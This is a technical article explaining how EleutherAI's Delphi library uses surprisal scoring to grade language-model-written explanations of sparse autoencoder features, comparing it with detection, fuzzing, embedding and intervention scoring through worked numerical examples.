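# Surprisal scoring of sparse autoencoder feature explanations in EleutherAI's Delphi library

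## Why explanations of model features need a score

Surprisal scoring grades short written descriptions of the units inside a language model. A researcher picks one unit, has a second language model write a sentence about the text on which that unit is active, and measures whether the sentence makes such text easier for a language model to predict. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method along with four other scores. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group where three of the paper's four authors worked, distributes the code as an open-source library called Delphi.

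The work belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a network's behavior by examining its internals.

### Features and their number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is one entry in this list. Most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them poor units of study.

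A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations in terms of cleaner units. Its encoder turns them into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few entries that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows, where x is the vector of activations, z the long list and x̂ the reconstruction:

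z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The W and b terms are weights that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty that pushes entries of z toward zero. Gao and colleagues' own variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a feature. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied have as many as 262,000 features, of which typically fewer than 60 are active on a given token.

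Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each feature an index but no name. Someone has to read the text on which the feature is active and work out what that text has in common, and there are far too many features for people to do this by hand. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 features in one modest SAE at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, compared with 239,616 neurons. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the release that includes those SAEs, has more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Labeling them all at one minute each would take about 250 years of full-time work. Gao and colleagues trained a single SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind (2025) has since released a successor to Gemma Scope that covers every size of Gemma 3.

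### The pipeline

Paulo and colleagues hand the labeling to language models, in three steps.

First, they run the subject model, whose features they want to explain, over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text dataset, and store where and how strongly each feature was active. Many features are rarely active even in a sample this large. In the SAEs with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of features were active no more than 200 times and 15% were never active. In the library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the developers recommend storing at least 10 million tokens.

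Second, an explainer model writes the explanation. The authors used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave it 40 activating contexts per feature, which are 32-token passages in which the feature is active on at least one token. Markers surround the active tokens, and the activation strengths follow each passage. One worked example in the prompt contains the phrases "over the moon" and "than meets the eye", with the sample explanation "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The authors estimate that this step costs $200 per million features. They also acknowledge that a feature that depends on a longer stretch of text will probably get a bad explanation.

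Third, a scorer model grades the explanation on other contexts. The paper's comparisons of explanation methods used 100 activating contexts per feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strength, and 100 contexts in which the feature never activates.

The grading matters because the second step is unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. Paulo and colleagues describe one feature for which the 40 strongest contexts led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Contexts from the whole range of strengths led to a broader explanation that also included "buff" and "Buffy". The scorer sorted activating from non-activating contexts with 93% accuracy using the broader explanation, against 74% using the narrower one. For a feature about food, the strongest contexts worked better. They led to a clear explanation with 89% accuracy, while the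 wider sample led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles with 54%, barely above guessing.

More recent explanations have similar faults. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard for labeling SAE features. They checked its explanations of 50 features by hand and rejected 19. Seven misjudged how broad the feature was, seven described the input when the feature concerned the model's next word, two were plainly wrong, and three were hard to read. Their criteria were strict, so 38% is not a rate of outright error, but a user with a million labels would still want to know which ones to distrust.

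Developers can also use scores to tune the explainer, and a low average across a whole SAE may show that the SAE itself is poor. But a low score can come from a badly written explanation or from a feature that no short sentence describes, and the score alone does not show which. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) raises this as an objection to the whole approach.

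### Simulation scoring

Before 2024, the usual test of an explanation was simulation scoring, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues developed at OpenAI for neurons and described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). A language model receives the explanation and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Atkinson and Feucht point out in *Automated Interpretability* (2024) that this was a shortcut for a more direct test, which replaces the real activations in the subject model with the predicted ones and measures how the model's output changes. The direct test requires much more computation.

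Researchers adapted the method to SAEs with small changes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol in which GPT-4 writes an explanation from five strongly activating 64-token fragments, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 then simulates the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and score the explanations. Its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and that the procedure needed a lot of computing power.

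Paulo and colleagues later estimated that cost. Scoring one feature on 100 contexts takes about 105,000 input tokens with the cheaper form of simulation, and about 17,000 with detection, in which a model only classifies each context as activating the feature or not. For 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the scorer, they estimate $3,600 for simulation and $588 for detection. The cheaper form of simulation also requires the model's probabilities for the tokens of its own prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models did not supply. Without them, a researcher has to simulate token by token, which costs about $18,700 with Llama 70B or $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

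Because scoring was expensive, researchers scored each feature on few contexts, mostly ones in which it was strongly active. Even the random fragments in the protocol above had to show some variation in the feature's activation, so the feature was active somewhere in each of them. Researchers therefore hardly tested explanations on text in which the feature was inactive throughout.

That omission hides explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from the OpenAI project that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high simulation score. EleutherAI's blog post of July 30, 2024, which announced the library, uses a version of this example with "don't" and "won't" to show two ways an explanation can fail. Suppose a sample of text contains 100 passages with the word "stop". The word follows "don't"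 in ten of them and "won't" in another ten, and the feature is active only in those 20.

| Explanation | Passages it picks out | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'" (too broad) | 100, of which 20 are correct | 20% | 100% |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'" (too narrow) | 10, all correct | 100% | 50% |
| "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 20, all correct | 100% | 100% |

Precision is the share of the picked passages in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the active passages that the explanation picks out. If a simulation test uses only the 20 active passages, the first explanation looks as good as the third, because the test leaves out the 80 inactive passages that would show the first one's errors.

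Huang, Geiger and colleagues found the same weakness at scale when they audited OpenAI's explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4 had graded as well explained, and treated each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. Precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations were wrong. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. They considered simulation with GPT-4 too resource-intensive for measuring precision, so they used a much less demanding method whose explanations are short word patterns with wildcards.

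### Explanations as classifiers

Paulo and colleagues use a simpler test. They judge an explanation by how well it works as a binary classifier that sorts contexts into those that activate the feature and those that do not, and they no longer consider how strongly the feature is active.

Their reason is that feature activations are sparse, meaning they are zero almost everywhere. They argue that most of a feature's variance therefore comes from whether it is active at all. A crude predictor that outputs the feature's average active value when it predicts activity, and zero otherwise, should then capture most of that variance.

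The argument holds up reasonably well, although it needs more than sparsity. Let a feature be active on a share p of tokens, with mean μ and standard deviation σ when active. A yes-or-no predictor that is always right accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 − p)μ² / ((1 − p)μ² + σ²)

For a rare feature, this is close to μ² / (μ² + σ²). The predictor captures 80% of the variance if σ is half of μ, but only half if σ equals μ. The classifier view therefore suits features whose active values lie close together, and it discards more of the variance when those values vary widely.

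Some evidence suggests that a feature's activation strength carries meaning. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of five contexts that all activated the same feature, four from the strongest tenth of its range and one from the weakest, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With four weak contexts and one strong one, it did no better than chance. From the full set of comparisons, they rule out that most features are simple on-off signals with a single meaning.

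The better argument for the classifier view may be how much text doesn't activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a feature. At that rate, an explanation that wrongly matches one in 100 non-activating contexts produces about 100 false positives for every context it matches correctly. A test that used only activating contexts would miss all of these false positives.

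### How surprisal entered the library

EleutherAI's July 2024 blog post already included the classifier view, but not surprisal scoring. It covered detection, fuzzing (which tests whether highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature) and generation scoring, in which a model writes new text to fit the explanation and the score is how much of that text activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues added surprisal scoring in their October 2024 paper, along with scores based on text embeddings and on interventions in the subject model. The conference version, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

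The library was first called sae-auto-interp, and an entry at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists that name with the current Delphi address. The new name alludes to the inscription "Know thyself" at the temple of Delphi. The paper sometimes uses "latents" for features, and later versions use "interpretations" for explanations.

### Surprisal, cross-entropy and AUROC

Surprisal scoring compares how well a language model predicts a context with and without a relevant explanation, and three standard quantities go into it.

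**Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a piece of text, so unlikely text has high surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

**Cross-entropy loss** is the average surprisal per token. If a text consists of those two tokens, its total surprisal is 4 bits and its loss is 2 bits per token. Most software uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit from bits to nats.

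**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a number separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen activating context gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. If two activating contexts have the values 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-activating ones have 0.6 and 0.1, the activating context has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

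AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it needs no cutoff for counting a context as a match. It is still used to grade explanations. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for up to 50 activating and 50 inactive examples per feature, plus a harder set of inactive examples on which a similar feature is active.

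## How the surprisal score is computed

For a context x, an explanation z and a fixed default explanation z̃, Paulo and colleagues define the information value of the explanation as

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃)

where p is the probability that the scorer model gives to the context when the description comes before it. The default explanation is the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". The surprisal score is the AUROC of the information value over a set of activating and non-activating contexts.

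The scorer's loss on a text is the text's negative log-probability, so the information value is also the amount by which the loss on the context falls when the explanation replaces the default description. A value of 0 means the context is equally probable under both descriptions. A value of 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) means the explanation doubles the context's probability, and −0.69 means the explanation halves it.

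This difference is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, p(x | z) / p(x | z̃). If the scorer's probabilities under the explanation matched the true distribution of activating contexts, and its probabilities under the default matched that of non-activating contexts, no other ranking could have a higher AUROC. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. Real scorers fall well short of this ideal, but it explains why the method compares two probabilities instead of using only the one under the explanation.

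### The prompt and the two losses

The first line of the prompt introduces a description of some feature of text and a list of examples containing it. Several complete entries follow, each with a description and a few matching sentences. The descriptions that Paulo and colleagues print cover the Antichrist and the Apocalypse, four-digit years, banking, and the word "The" at the start of a sentence. Many of the sentences are fragments, much like real contexts, which are cut by token count. The explanation being tested comes next, in place of another description, followed by the context.

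These entries replace the instructions that a chat model would get. They show that the text below a description fits it, and that a description can be about a broad subject or a single word.

For each context, the scorer processes the prompt once with the explanation and once with the default, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss over the tokens of the context. The information value is the loss under the default minus the loss under the explanation. With 100 contexts of each kind, as in the paper's comparison of scores, each feature requires 400 losses and gives 10,000 pairs. The losses under the default do not depend on the explanation, so a researcher who tests several explanations on the same contexts can compute them once.

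The activating contexts come equally from each tenth of the range of activation strength, so the score is the average of ten AUROCs, one for each tenth. Contexts in which the feature is barely active therefore count as much as those in which it is most active. An explanation that perfectly separated the upper five tenths from the non-activating contexts, but did no better than guessing on the lower five, would score 0.75.

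With samples of this size, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual approximation, so a gap between 0.70 and 0.74 for two different features could easily be chance. A researcher can detect smaller differences between two explanations of the same feature by testing both on the same contexts.

Paulo and colleagues do not specify whether they summed or averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of a context. Their formula uses the log-probability of the whole context, which is a sum, but the paper's appendix refers to cross-entropy loss, which usually means an average. Both would rank contexts in the same order if every context had the same number of tokens. However, the 32 tokens of a context are tokens of the subject model, and a scorer from another model family splits the same text differently, so the number of scorer tokens can vary. For example, a context with a reduction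 of 6 nats over 40 scorer tokens ranks above one with 5 nats over 25 by the sum, but below it by the average, at 0.15 nats per token against 0.20.

### The scorer

Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B for surprisal scoring, and the Instruct version for detection, fuzzing and simulation. A base model is the natural choice for surprisal scoring, which needs good probabilities for fragments of web pages, because it has been trained only to predict text. The further training that teaches an instruct model to answer requests changes the probabilities it gives to ordinary text. Detection needs a model with that training because the model has to follow instructions and return a list of labels.

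The method needs the probability the scorer model assigns to each token in an existing text, so access to the model's replies is not enough. As with the form of simulation that takes less compute, this rules out closed models whose providers withhold the probabilities of prompt tokens. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes the same restriction for Inspect's loss-based scorers. Of the providers Inspect works with, only vLLM, a program for running open models efficiently, and Amazon's SageMaker, which must also run vLLM, support the necessary setting. One Inspect scorer measures the loss over an entire input. Another measures it only over the final target tokens, given the text before them, which is the kind of measurement surprisal scoring requires.

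The scorer is also a different model from the subject model. In the comparison of scores, the features came from Gemma 2 9B and the surprisal values from Llama. The subject model is used only to sort the contexts into activating and non-activating ones. A high surprisal score therefore does not mean that the explanation would help Gemma predict the text, or that the feature affects Gemma's predictions. The score also depends on the scorer's abilities, since a weak model may fail to use a correct explanation.

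### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A feature has four activating contexts, A to D, and four non-activating ones, E to H. All losses are in nats, summed over each context.

| Context | Feature active? | Loss with default | Loss with explanation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 95 | 87 | 8 |
| B | yes | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| C | yes | 110 | 109 | 1 |
| D | yes | 88 | 85 | 3 |
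| E | no | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| F | no | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| G | no | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| H | no | 101 | 105 | −4 |

Four activating and four non-activating contexts make 16 pairs. A, B and D each have a larger reduction than all four non-activating contexts, which gives 12 correct pairs. C has a larger reduction than E, G and H but a smaller one than F, which adds three more. The surprisal score is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94.

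The table also shows why the default explanation is necessary. Ranking the contexts by their loss with the explanation alone, and treating a low loss as a sign of an activating context, would put only seven of the 16 pairs in the right order. That gives an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The feature is inactive in context E, but E has the lowest loss because its text is easy to predict under any description. Context C has the highest loss because its text is hard to predict.

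### What the score ignores

Any change that preserves the order of the reductions also preserves the score.

If we subtract 10 from every reduction in the example, the activating contexts have −2, −5, −9 and −7, and the non-activating ones have −12, −8, −10 and −14. The explanation now makes every context harder to predict than the default does, but the score is still 0.94. Paulo and colleagues motivate the method with the idea that a good explanation lowers the scorer's loss on activating contexts, but the AUROC does not measure whether the loss goes down.

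An overly narrow explanation could produce this pattern. For example, a feature might be active on American football in general, while its explanation mentions only one team's tight end. Most football passages are about something else, so they may well be less probable under this explanation than under "Various unrelated sentences". Passages about cooking or tax law would become even less probable. The football passages would rank above the others, and the explanation would get a high score despite being wrong about most of the football passages.

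The same property is useful when an explanation lowers the loss on every context by a similar amount, as "fragments of English web pages" might. Such an explanation would score near 0.5, which is right because it doesn't distinguish the contexts that activate the feature from those that don't.

Dividing every reduction by 100 instead lowers the best context's reduction from 8 nats to 0.08 but leaves the score at 0.94. The explanation makes the text about 3,000 times more probable at 8 nats and about 8% more probable at 0.08. The score measures how well the explanation separates the two groups of contexts, so a researcher who also wants to know how much the explanation helps has to report the average reduction on activating contexts too.

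Two cases help check an implementation. If the explanation is identical to the default, every information value is 0, every pair is a tie, and the score is 0.5 under the usual rule that a tie counts as half. If we reverse the sign of every reduction in the example, the score falls to 1/16, or about 0.06. A score far below 0.5 suggests that the explanation fits the non-activating contexts better than the activating ones, or that the code subtracts in the wrong order.

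### What the default explanation does and does not cancel

Subtracting the loss under the default removes most of the effect of how predictable the text is, along with whatever the opening line and the finished entries contribute equally to both runs. The wording of the default can still affect the score. In the paper's illustration of the method, the alternative to the football explanation is "Sentences about dogs", which is easy to understand but would be a poor baseline in practice. Any non-activating context about dogs would get a very low information value, which would raise the score of almost any explanation unrelated to dogs.

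"Various unrelated sentences" is more neutral but still has some content. It describes prose better than computer code, tables or lists of numbers. A language model may therefore predict code better when given almost any other description, even an irrelevant one. If a feature is active mainly in code and the non-activating contexts are mainly prose, this improvement could raise the score of a poor explanation.

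Predictable text also limits how much an explanation can reduce the loss. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reduction for a context cannot exceed its loss under the default. Standard license text, for example, may have a total loss of only 4 nats because the scorer already predicts nearly every word. Even a perfect explanation cannot reduce that loss by more than 4 nats, while the loss on an ordinary passage that starts at 95 can change by much more in either direction. Features that respond to boilerplate may therefore get lower scores than their explanations merit.

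Another problem is that language models tend to give higher probability to words that already occur in the prompt. An explanation can therefore score higher by listing the words on which a feature is active, and a longer list contains more words that can recur. The three-word default provides no comparable help. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that none of their scores accounts for an explanation's length, although they think shorter explanations are generally more useful and plan to reflect this in later metrics.

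Finally, the subtraction does not remove noise from tokens unrelated to the feature. A feature may be active on one token out of 32, but the loss covers all of them, and swapping one description for another slightly changes the probability of each. In another invented example, the right explanation lowers the loss on the active token by 1 nat, and the loss on each of the other 31 tokens shifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. If these shifts are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.1 nats per context, slightly more than the signal. With normally distributed noise of the same size in both groups, the score would be about 0.74, even though the explanation is correct and the scorer uses it on every activating context. The effect should be weaker for features that concern the subject of a whole passage, where the explanation can help with many tokens at once.

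### The implementation in Delphi

Delphi's documentation has only a short entry on surprisal scoring. The scorer uses a base model to compute the loss over a set of examples. It loads this model through AutoModelForCausalLM, a general-purpose class for text-predicting models in a HuggingFace library. Models that write or grade explanations in words can instead run locally on vLLM or remotely through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models.

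A HuggingFace model returns a probability for every possible token at every position, which is enough to calculate the loss. However, the user has to hold the model in memory. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A smaller base model would fit, but its scores would not be directly comparable with those in the paper.

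Surprisal scoring is not part of the library's default run. In version 0.1.3, the developers' starter command explains 100 features and scores them with detection only. For surprisal, they refer users to an example script, surprisal.py, in the experiments folder. The setup is otherwise similar to that of the other scorers, and it can use explanations saved from an earlier run. The developers keep a separate branch, article_version, for reproducing the published results. They warn that the main version is still changing and may require slightly different usage.

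## How surprisal scoring differs from detection, fuzzing, embedding and intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their scores with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" and a passage that fits it, "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss". In surprisal scoring, the explanation should raise the probability of this passage more than that of unrelated passages. Detection and fuzzing instead prompt a model to judge whether a passage fits the explanation. Embedding scoring measures the similarity between the explanation and the passage, and intervention scoring amplifies the feature inside the subject model and examines the resulting text.

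### Detection

In detection, an instruct model reads the explanation and five passages in random order. It returns a list with a 1 for each passage that has the described feature and a 0 for each of the others. The Gronkowski passage should get a 1, and a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. The passages without the feature are a random sample of text where the feature is inactive.

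In detection, the scorer judges whole passages, so the method does not test whether the explanation identifies the right token. If the feature were active on football team names, and those names usually appeared near players' positions, the tight-end explanation could still score highly. Surprisal scoring has the same weakness because it uses the loss over the whole passage.

Detection also depends on how the scorer reads the explanation. In one worked example in the prompt, the correct label is 0 for a passage about a defensive end and 1 for a passage about a tackle and a guard. All three are football positions and none is a tight end, so the labels fit neither a broad reading of the explanation (any football position) nor a narrow one (only tight ends).

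*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, uses a similar score. GPT-4o mini judges 14 passages per feature: ten random ones, two with the highest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation strength. Each passage therefore accounts for about seven percentage points of a feature's accuracy.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing works at the token level. The instruct model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. For example, it should accept marks around "tight end" in the Gronkowski passage and reject marks around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches.

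In the procedure EleutherAI described in July 2024, the negative examples are also passages in which the feature is active, but with the wrong tokens marked. A scorer therefore cannot succeed just by recognizing a passage's topic, such as football. For each tenth of the activation range, the researchers marked five passages correctly and two incorrectly. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of marked tokens across all examples.

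However, fuzzing can fail to penalize an explanation that names the right token but omits the context it needs. For the earlier "don't stop" and "won't stop" feature, the explanation "the word 'stop'" fits every correctly marked passage and none of the incorrectly marked ones, so it can get a perfect score. Detection would catch the error only if some inactive passages contained "stop".

The marks can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and uses a modified version of Delphi's predecessor. In most activating passages, the middle token had the strongest activation. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language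 models given the explanations. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. The current version of Delphi has a related flaw because it always marks the same position in its negative examples.

Chen found little sign that the language models used this shortcut. In the few examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Still, a high fuzzing score is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can do better. Surprisal scoring does not show the model any marks, so this shortcut cannot affect it.

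Fuzzing was also the least dependable method that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. When they paraphrased the explanations, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection on two subject models, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. With a different random draw of activating examples, detection's share fell to 0.18 and 0.07. They did not test surprisal scoring.

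### Embedding

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. The query is an instruction to retrieve sentences related to the explanation, and an embedding model turns it and each passage into vectors. The cosine similarity between the query and a passage is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The score is the AUROC of these similarities. The Gronkowski passage should be closer to the query than the passage about months.

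Paulo and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter embedding model and found no significant improvement with a 7-billion-parameter one. However, a single vector has to represent the whole passage, so a report on the Patriots' new stadium might be almost as close to the query as one about their tight end.

Paulo and Belrose later developed a related score that uses embeddings of the examples and needs no explanation.

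| Method | Question | Model | Negative examples | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does the passage fit the explanation? | Instruct model | Random inactive passages | Right passages, wrong token |
| Fuzzing | Do the marked tokens fit the explanation? | Instruct model | Active passages with wrong tokens marked | Right token, missing context |
| Embedding | Is the passage similar to the explanation? | Small embedding model | Random inactive passages | Right subject, wrong detail |
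| Surprisal | Does the explanation make the passage more probable than the default does? | Base model | Random inactive passages | Right passages, wrong token |
| Intervention | Does text written with the feature amplified make the explanation more probable? | Subject model and base model | Text written without amplification | Wrong account of when the feature is active |

Random inactive passages rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on "tight end", but its explanation covers all football positions. If one inactive passage in 1,000 mentions another position, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one, so detection, embedding and surprisal scoring will usually all miss the error.

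Delphi offers hard negatives as an alternative. According to its documentation, it can use FAISS, a similarity search tool, to find inactive passages whose embeddings resemble those of the activating ones. This should make all three tests stricter. Embedding scores may drop more than the others, because the search selects passages that are hard to distinguish from the activating ones by their embeddings.

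### Surprisal as an implicit form of detection

Detection concerns the probability that a description fits a text, while surprisal scoring uses the probability of the text given a description. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose the scorer is coherent, meaning that all its probabilities come from one joint distribution over descriptions and texts. For a text x and an explanation z,

p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

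where p(z) is the probability of the explanation before the scorer sees the text. The same equation holds for the default explanation z̃. Dividing the first equation by the second removes p(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃) = log [p(z | x) / p(z̃ | x)] − log [p(z) / p(z̃)]

The left side is the information value. The first term on the right is the log-odds of the explanation over the default, "Various unrelated sentences", given the text. The last term is the same for every text, so ranking texts by information value is the same as ranking them by these log-odds.

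The last term does matter to a scorer that has to answer yes or no. In the previous section's worked example, the explanation reduced the loss by 8 nats on context A, where the feature was active, and by 2 nats on context F, where it was not. If the explanation and the default start out equally probable, the explanation has a probability of 88% given context F, and a yes-or-no scorer would wrongly accept it. If the explanation starts at 1%, its probability is 7% for F and 97% for A, so the scorer gets both right, but the surprisal score is unchanged.

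Earlier research on text classification gives some reason to prefer the surprisal direction. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared "direct" models, which predict a label from a text, with "channel" models, which predict the text from a label. The channel models did significantly better with few training examples, and their results varied less. Min and colleagues point out that a channel model has to explain every word of the input. This is also a drawback for surprisal scoring, because most words in a passage may have nothing to do with the feature. The study also predates the instruct models that Paulo and colleagues used for detection.

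Real language models satisfy the equation only roughly. They compute p(x | z) from a prompt that puts the description first and p(z | x) from one that puts the text first, and their training does not guarantee that the two are consistent.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tested this identity on base models. In one example, the model assigns probabilities to Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the speaker's favorite author, before and after the speaker expresses a preference for social observers. The change in log-odds should equal the log-ratio of the probabilities the model gives to the remark under each author. Across 6,460 such comparisons, the two quantities correlated at 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The observed changes were also too small, with a slope of 0.46 where perfect agreement would give 1.

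A slope below 1 would not by itself affect the surprisal score, since only the order of the texts counts. The imperfect correlation is more of a problem because the two methods can put texts in different orders. Agreement improved with model size, but Imran and colleagues tested no model larger than about 15 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how closely the 70-billion-parameter surprisal scorer satisfies the equation.

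Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without reasoning, but improve greatly when they can reason step by step and run code. A detection scorer that uses a newer model could do both. Surprisal scoring has no step for reasoning because it reads the probabilities of a fixed text directly from a base model.

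Even a perfectly coherent scorer could give different results on detection and surprisal scoring. The detection prompt doesn't include the default explanation and presents five passages together, while surprisal scoring handles each passage separately.

### Intervention scoring

The four methods above test whether an explanation matches the text on which a feature is active. Intervention scoring tests whether it describes what the feature does to the subject model's output. Paulo and colleagues define the score of an intervention I with explanation z as

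S(I, z; π) = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

Here x is a prompt from a set of prompts π, i is a continuation the subject model generates with the intervention, and g is a continuation it generates without the intervention. E is an average, and p is the probability the scorer assigns to the explanation given the continuation. If the scorer assigns "tight end position" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 100 after text generated with the feature amplified, the difference in log probability is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

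The conditioning is the reverse of surprisal scoring, which measures the probability of a text given an explanation. The subtraction therefore corrects for how probable the explanation's wording already is, rather than for how predictable the text is.

A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same output whatever the prompt, and that output would be easy to describe. Intervention scoring therefore compares interventions of equal strength. Strength is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For each feature, the amplification is adjusted until the average KL divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value.

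The experiment used 40 prompts per feature, ten for writing the explanation and 30 for scoring it. The prompts came from 64-token passages that activated the feature at a range of strengths, each cut off at the first token on which the feature was active. The subject model then continued each prompt with up to eight new tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The scorer was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompt consisted of passages, each followed by a statement of what was amplified in it. For example, "My favorite food is oranges" was followed by "fruits and vegetables".

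These explanations were also generated differently. The explainer, again Llama 3.1 8B, received the prompts and the tokens whose probability the intervention raised most, then summarized what the feature promotes.

The intervention scores were compared with two baselines. One used an SAE with 131,072 random features, to test whether amplifying any direction in the model's activations would have a describable effect. The other kept the trained features but shuffled their explanations, to test whether the score depends on which explanation a feature is given. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the trained features scored higher than the random ones, especially under stronger interventions, and the real explanations scored higher than the shuffled ones. Scores were generally higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

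One feature at layer 32 makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across the layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The paper concludes that features with low fuzzing scores are, on average, easier to explain by their effects. The evidence for this is modest because the correlation was small and did not appear in every layer, and the two scores were for different explanations of each feature, written by explainers of different sizes.

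Surprisal scoring cannot reward an explanation for describing such effects correctly, because it uses the subject model only to sort contexts. Where a feature is active depends on the SAE's encoder, while the effect of amplifying it depends on its decoder vector, the direction it adds to the model's activations. If we replaced that vector, the feature could promote entirely different words, but the same passages would activate it and every explanation would keep its surprisal score.

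The explanation "words about reputation" might still get a surprisal score above 0.5, because the feature tends to be active where such words are likely to come next, and those words may appear later in the passage. But it would get the same score if amplifying the feature had no effect.

EleutherAI described a harder case, a feature in the small language model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation and promoted words such as "her" and "she". To use the correct explanation, a scorer reading ordinary text would have to predict where Pythia was about to favor a gendered pronoun.

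Later work on steering (amplifying features to control a model's output) supports the distinction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes a feature that activates strongly on tokens like "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school" instead of producing text about the concept. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

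Explanations can also incorporate a feature's effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two ways to do this. VocabProj uses the decoder vector to estimate which tokens a feature promotes, while TokenChange amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more probable. VocabProj takes little compute, but *From Input to Output* (2026) cautions that in shallow layers its results often just resemble the tokens that activate the feature.

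### Cost

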